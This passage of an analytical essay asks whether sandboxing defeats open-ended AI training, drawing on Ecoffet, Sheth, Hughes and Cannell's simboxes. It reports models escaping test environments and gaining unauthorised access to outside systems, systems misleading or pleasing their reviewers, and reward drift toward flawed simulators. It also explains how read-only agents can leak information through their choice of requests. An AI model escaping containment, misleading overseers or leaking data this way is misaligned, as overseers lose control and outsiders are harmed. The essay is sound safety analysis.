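Practical guides to building agents mostly advise against letting them learn by trial and error on live systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that exploration includes actions nobody anticipated, so an agent learning on a real website could press a delete button ten thousand times overnight. It recommends training on copies of websites until the agent is ready for use, then limiting what it may do and requiring human approval for risky actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that other laboratories can reproduce results from a controlled environment, and that increasing the difficulty gradually greatly reduces the practice an agent needs. These are good reasons to train most agents on copies, but they do not show that a copy can keep supplying an open-ended system with novelty.

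*Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025), a position paper on simulated societies, agrees that fixed worlds are too limited. It proposes a simulation in which agents and environment keep changing each other, and does not call for live deployment. This is a plausible alternative, but someone still has to show that such a simulation does not level off as earlier ones did.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes making this transition in stages. Researchers can repeat a rare disaster in a simulator, change one factor at a time and inspect things the agent cannot see. They should then add delays, other agents and changing rules, and allow limited contact with the real system before widening it. The final evidence has to come from the environment where the agent will work. This is sensible advice for an agent with a known job, but an open-ended agent may never settle on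 the job its developers tested.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an online experiment by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network in which AI agents have their own cryptocurrency tokens. When an agent's tokens reach a total valuation of $500,000, it can produce two new agents, and its token holders vote on their characteristics. In theory, the agents evolve ideas faster than people could. The token holders act as live human judges, but they reward a rising token price, so an agent could succeed by attracting speculators without having an interesting idea.

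### A comparison that would test the claim

To find out whether live contact with the internet matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. With three groups of agents, they could separate the effect of receiving new information from the effect of acting online.

| Group | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The current internet | Real sites, through its own accounts |
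| Read-only | The current internet | Nothing outside its own files |
| Sealed | A copy saved on the first day | Simulated sites and people inside the copy |

*C-World* (2026) suggests how to build part of the copy. Its agents carry out tasks through live services, and records of those tasks help to build a simulated version of the services. Language models would have to simulate the people, which would probably be the least realistic part.

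The groups would use the same mixture of models, the same instructions and the same daily allowance, all fixed for the whole trial. If a person repaired one group's software, the others would get the same repair. Each group would also need several separate communities, because six agents that talk to one another are closer to one observation than to six. With five communities of six agents in each of the three groups, there would be 90 agents. At $15 a day each, running them for 180 days would cost $243,000, before paying anyone to build the copy or study the results.

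The researchers could score the output using the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. Every month, they would train a new predictor on everything a community had produced so far and test it on later work. Suppose the predictor trained on the first month has a loss of 2.0 on month three and 2.4 on month six. The rising loss is a sign of novelty. If a predictor trained on the first five months has a loss of only 2.1 on month six, the additional history has made that month's work easier to predict, which is a sign of learnability.

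The live and read-only groups would have an unfair advantage, because an agent that copied each day's headlines would look novel. The predictor should therefore read the same news, so that the score reflects what the agents added to it.

One predictor could still miss important changes. *TerraLingua* notes that researchers usually have to choose in advance which features to measure, while open-ended systems produce novelty in unexpected ways. People should therefore also judge whether each work is interesting and whether they learned anything from it, without knowing which group produced it. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent could master new mazes forever without learning to do anything else, so researchers should also test the agents on unfamiliar tasks to see whether they have become more capable.

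If the sealed communities levelled off while the other two groups kept going, that would be good evidence that a live inflow of information matters. If only the live group kept going, that would mean agents also need to act on the world. If all three levelled off together, the likely causes would be the models or the software around them, and internet access alone would not fix either. A sealed group that kept pace for six months could still fall behind later as its copy of the internet aged.

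## Whether a sandbox defeats open-ended training

The live group in that comparison would be the riskiest to run, because its agents could harm strangers in ways that nobody could undo. If it also proved to be the only group that kept producing anything new, developers would face an awkward choice. A critic of sandboxes could put the problem as a short argument:

1. An open-ended system needs contact with the outside world.
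2. Safe training needs isolation from the outside world.
3. Therefore safe open-ended training defeats itself, because the isolation that makes it safe also makes it run dry.

A sandbox defeats open-ended training only if the contact that the system needs is the same contact that safety rules out. For example, a telephone lets a quarantined patient have the conversation they need without spreading infection through their breath.

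Whether a sandbox defeats open-ended training depends on whether it restricts starting material, the inflow of new information, or action. A large stock of starting material seems to matter a great deal for producing results people care about, but loading old text into a machine before it runs does not in itself harm anyone. New information matters for facts the system cannot derive and for tastes that change, and receiving it changes nothing outside the machine. Action worries safety researchers most, but there is the least evidence that open-ended systems need it. OpenLife's agents could act online, but nobody measured whether this kept their work novel. The main exception is physical experiment, since some facts can be learned only by testing.

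A sandbox limits what gets out of a system, while a closed system lets nothing in. A machine that receives a newspaper every morning but can send nothing out is sandboxed but not closed. If a machine receives nothing but engineers build its designs the next day, it is closed, but its sandbox does little to limit its effect on the outside world.

Few developers need a system to keep going forever, so the dilemma applies only if, within the period people care about, a system needs to act in a way that people cannot make safe.

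### Creativity and control

Safety researchers have good reasons for wanting some isolation. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. In an ordinary training run, developers choose a goal and reward progress toward it. In an open-ended search, they set up conditions that they hope will lead to creative results, so they have less direct control over what the system produces.

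What the designer wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want sex and use birth control. When developers train a program to sort photographs, what they want and what they reward are nearly the same, but in an open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about what will eventually lead to something good.

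One thought experiment illustrates the tension between control and discovery with two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, an agency decides what they study and restricts what they tell each other. The controlled society will probably make little progress, while the free one may also discover and publish better ways to build weapons. The comparison leaves out the arrangement a sandbox would allow, in which scientists could study anything they liked as long as someone read their findings before release.

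The evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia for pest control failed to control the pest and badly damaged local ecosystems. The breeders kept their foxes in captivity and chose which ones reproduced, whereas nobody could recapture the toads. These two cases prove little, but they fit the idea that control is easier before release than after.

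Hughes and colleagues similarly warn that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts immediately in its environment. But their account also gives a reason not to isolate it completely. If its products become too complicated for people to follow, nobody can give it informed guidance, and it stops being open-ended for those people because they can no longer learn from it. Safety therefore requires some contact with people, who must be able to observe the system and understand what they see. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to direct such a system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness.

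### Why unpredictability comes with the definition

Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is built into open-endedness, because the novelty condition guarantees that harder-to-predict artifacts keep coming. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened, a loss of 3 bits corresponds to a probability of one in eight and a loss of 10 bits to one in 1,024. (They state the result in terms of average probabilities, which need not fall whenever the average loss rises, but the loss is enough to make the point.)

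A safety check therefore goes out of date. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ would do and $M_t$ what the observer knows at time $t$. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t],$$

and the observer accepts an artifact if this is below some limit $\epsilon$. Every artifact up to next month may pass, and one from the month after may not. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people have to keep checking for as long as the system runs, and they suggest sandboxes as one way to reduce risk while methods of oversight mature.

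But an artifact can be surprising without being dangerous. We can't predict AlphaZero's best moves in Go, though we know each will put a stone on an empty point or pass. The observer's loss may cover only the moves, while the possible harm depends on what the program can reach. A sandbox is meant to make that reach predictable without limiting how inventive the program can be at Go.

Sandboxes do not always contain AI models. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those models were not running open-ended searches, so the incidents are better evidence about how developers build test environments than about open-endedness. Still, a system rewarded for trying things it has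 not tried before is more likely than most to find a gap in its sandbox.

A system in a secure sandbox can make mistakes that would be disastrous outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the problem of finding good results without ever testing a catastrophic one, and propose a simple benchmark in which a program must discover as many new robot behaviours as it can without ever hitting a wall. In a simulator, the robot can hit the wall repeatedly without harm. The risk then comes when the robot leaves the simulator, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to come from differences between simulation and reality. They suggest training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants of the obstacle courses and see which walkers fell over.

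Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, novelty and speed form an impossible triangle, in which improving two worsens the third. They do not prove this rough rule, but it is useful for thinking about sandboxes, because much of what a system loses in a sandbox is speed. The novelty condition sets no deadline for the next surprise, so a system whose reviewers release one design a month can still be open-ended.

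Whether a sandbox defeats open-ended training depends more on whether its limits can change than on how strict they are. One safeguard that Sheth and colleagues discuss is keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe. If that region never changes, the system will probably exhaust what is interesting in it, as POET exhausted the variety that its stumps and gaps allowed. If reviewers extend the region whenever they have understood what is in it, the search can continue, but only as fast as they can review it.

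### Arrangements between sealed and free

Developers can choose from many arrangements between a sealed machine and an agent with its own bank account. The table lists seven. Its entries come from reasoning about how each would work, not from a side-by-side trial.

| Arrangement | Source of novelty it restores | Main risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, no human data | None from outside, only the consequences of built-in rules | Results that people cannot follow | Heavy computing, and little that people want |
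| Sealed, pretrained model | Human culture and knowledge up to the day of sealing | The model already knows about computers, security and people | Knowledge and taste go out of date |
| Periodic curated data | Recent facts, problems and tastes | Planted or one-sided material | Staff to choose the data, and delay |
| Live read-only access | Whatever people are publishing now | Requests carry information out, and hostile pages come in | Filters, records of every request, or a local copy |
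| Human reviewers | Current human judgement, and answers to questions | The system learns to please or mislead them | Reviewers' time |
| Laboratory with a fixed set of experiments | Physical facts that nobody has recorded | Dangerous products or damaged equipment | Equipment, and tests that nobody can speed up |
| Free internet access | Current culture, and the ability to ask, trade and persuade | Harm to outsiders that nobody can reverse | Constant supervision and repair |

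The rows are not strictly ordered by risk. A sealed language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about computer security, while a program trained only to operate a furnace may have learned nothing about computers. If both escaped, the furnace program would probably do less damage, although it had more contact with the world while it was running.

Developers can also combine the sources of novelty in the table. A pretrained model with a monthly delivery of new papers, three reviewers and a small laboratory would have most of them and still be unable to send an email. Such combinations are the main reason to reject the dilemma as a general claim. Whether they would keep producing novelty for years is an open empirical question.

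Unlike a delivery of text, human reviewers can react to what the system has just made. The experiments with mixed networks of people and AI suggest that reviewers also add variety, though only if they differ from the system and from one another. But a reviewer's approval is also a reward, and a system can learn to get it without doing good work. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them.

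Human reviewers are also slow. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a search that depends on human choices can be impractical at scale, and suggest guiding it with models of human preferences. Such a model would be another proxy for human feedback, and would become outdated as tastes change. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. Reviewing each iteration for ten minutes would take one person about 83 working years. In practice, an automatic test can discard nearly all the programs and leave people a handful to read. This works for bin packing because a computer can count the bins, but it works much less well for stories or political ideas.

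### Questions and results that leave the sandbox

A system with read-only access to the live web still acts on it, because fetching a page means sending a request. Suppose the system may read any of 1,024 pages and send nothing else. Each choice of page can reveal 10 bits to whoever runs the site. A thousand requests a day can reveal 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or some 200 words. On a badly built website, opening a link may also delete a record or place an order.

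Developers can keep a system's search requests from reaching the outside world by copying the material first. For example, they could download every new scientific paper each night and let the system search the copy. The system would still choose what to read, but only from what people have already written.

The system cannot get answers to new questions from a copy, so it loses the advantage that well-chosen questions gave in the locker example. The developers can restore some of that advantage by letting the system write down its questions and having a person decide which to ask. Approved questions still leave the sandbox, and a cleverly worded one could influence the person who reads it. But a person reviews each question first, which limits how many the system can ask.

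The other complication is that people build open-ended systems for their output, and any output that people use has left the sandbox. If a company installs a program that a sealed system wrote, the system's work is now running on the company's computers. Publishing a result also affects the outside world, even if a person does the publishing. A sandbox that let nothing out would be safe, but it would make the system useless.

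A sandbox therefore cannot keep a system from affecting the world, but it can hold back what the system produces until people decide whether to use it. How much this helps depends on whether people can recognize a dangerous product. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is correct, but not whether the theorem could be used to break the encryption that a bank relies on. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries, most of them harmless and one of them useful for making a dangerous biological agent. Isolation during training does not prevent that discovery from being misused if the reviewers then publish it.

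Developers also cannot avoid the problem by letting very little out. A narrow channel is a good safeguard for a system that only answers yes or no, because a single bit cannot contain a plan or a virus. But an open-ended system has to show its observer enough to keep them learning, so its products are usually large and intricate. The observer has to be able to study them, which takes time, and a review needs that time anyway.

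### Cannell's agents in a world without our knowledge

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, treats human data as part of the danger, while most proposals for safe training treat it as harmless and focus on the system's behavior. He thinks an AI that is somewhat more capable than people, has learned from much of the internet and knows it is in a simulation could be hard to contain. He therefore proposes raising agents in simulated worlds that contain no modern knowledge, and calls our accumulated writing a "precious, dangerous data bounty" that nobody should share with an untested AI.

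He calls these worlds "simboxes". A simple one could be a text adventure that a language model runs, and a later one could look like a detailed fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Agents are born and die in the simulation. They have no words for computation or simulation, so he thinks they would be less likely than we are to work out that their world is artificial. He compares them to a genius born in a village in 400 BCE, who might become a Pythagoras but would more likely become a farmer.

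The worlds test whether a given design produces agents that care about others. In one scenario, an agent that has acquired great powers can give up its life to bring all the other agents back, or rule for ever at their expense. Human judges watch and score the agents, which never learn they are being judged, because an agent that knew might be kind only to earn a reward. For the same reason, Cannell wants to avoid worlds whose religions promise reward after death for good behaviour.

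Information mostly flows out of the sandbox, and for risky agents perhaps only a score leaves it. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits, which is enough to compare two designs but far too little to smuggle out a plan.

The proposal's strength is that it limits what agents know as well as what they can reach. An agent that has never heard of a network can hardly set out to break into one. But it can still exploit a fault in its world by accident, without knowing what a simulator is, just as an agent in a learned world could find that walls vanish when it turns its back. And if the world runs on a language model trained on internet text, a simulated villager might reveal something the agents were never supposed to learn.

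Open-ended training in a sandbox would make an agent's discoveries less relevant to humans. An agent that had mastered a magic system could make many discoveries about spells, but almost none of them would be useful to us. Its mathematics might be useful, since the prime numbers are the same in any world where agents can count, but someone would have to translate it. As with board games, people would understand whatever they had built into the rules. The lack of useful discoveries does not trouble Cannell, because he wants to test designs and does not expect the agents to discover anything for us.

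His method also still needs human data. He estimates that, ideally, simboxes would add only one final training run outside the box, in which the chosen design learns from human knowledge. An open-ended system would start to interest people during that run, but its ignorance would no longer be a safeguard. An agent that was kind in a simulated world of wizards might not stay kind on the internet, which is another case of the gap between simulation and reality that Ecoffet and colleagues describe. The strongest models of 2026 learned from human text from the beginning, so a simbox would come too late for them.

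### A search for new alloys

A hypothetical search for alloys that stay strong at high temperatures shows how the arrangements differ in practice. Suppose the system can mix eight metals in steps of 5%. There are 888,030 possible mixtures and, with 100 ways of heating and cooling each one, about 89 million recipes. The observers are metallurgists who want surprising alloys they can learn from.

A sealed machine containing a physics simulator and a model pretrained on the old metallurgy literature could try recipes around the clock without hurting anyone. The pretraining would help it predict which recipes metallurgists find interesting, but it could check whether they work only in the simulator. Suppose one recipe in a thousand is good, and the simulator passes all of those but also wrongly passes one in a hundred of the rest. Out of 100,000 recipes, it passes 100 good ones and 999 bad ones,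 and the machine cannot tell them apart, however long it runs. If it learns to seek high scores, it will drift towards recipes the simulator overrates. Its reports may keep surprising metallurgists, but only about one in eleven of the recipes that pass will work in a real furnace.

Suppose the system now has a laboratory with a fixed set of experiments. A robot there can do only three things: mix the eight metals in ten-gram samples, heat them in a closed furnace up to a set temperature, and pull them until they break. At 20 samples a day, it tests all 1,099 recipes in 55 days. The system can use the 999 failures to correct its simulator. If the simulator then passes only one in a thousand bad recipes, about half the recipes it passes next time will be good.

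The set of experiments is fixed, but testing every recipe at this pace would take about 12,000 years. The system acts on the physical world, and people have approved every kind of action in advance. An approved mixture could still give off poisonous fumes, but the people who built the laboratory can plan for that with a sealed chamber and a fan.

A fixed laboratory limits the kinds of things the system can discover. If the robot measures only strength, it will never detect that a sample is an excellent magnet. Thompson's circuit came from an effect its designer had not thought to include, and a list of approved experiments tends to exclude such effects. The metallurgists could keep the samples and measure other properties later, or add a new instrument each year after checking that it is safe. They might also lose interest in the search long before it ran out of recipes, just as a small set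 of shapes and colours limited the variety of XLand's billions of tasks.

With unrestricted internet access, the system could also read the latest papers, ask a metallurgist why a sample cracked, and order tests from commercial laboratories. It might learn that another team had already published the system's best alloy, or that the price of cobalt had doubled and manufacturers now wanted alloys without it. A stranger might ask for an alloy that nobody on the project had considered, as a stranger's comment prompted one of OpenLife's agents to make a game. But the system could also order dangerous chemicals, pay for tests that no one had approved, or send a recipe to anyone who asked.

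Developers could get most of these benefits without giving the system free access. It could learn about the rival team and the price of cobalt from a nightly copy of the literature, and a member of staff could pass on its questions and place its orders. It would work more slowly and miss some lucky encounters that no one thinks to arrange. Those encounters are the best argument for free access, but nobody has measured how much they help.

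Under all three arrangements, the metallurgists end up with a recipe for the alloy. No restriction on the machine determines whether the alloy goes into a power station or a missile, because that depends on whom they give the recipe to.
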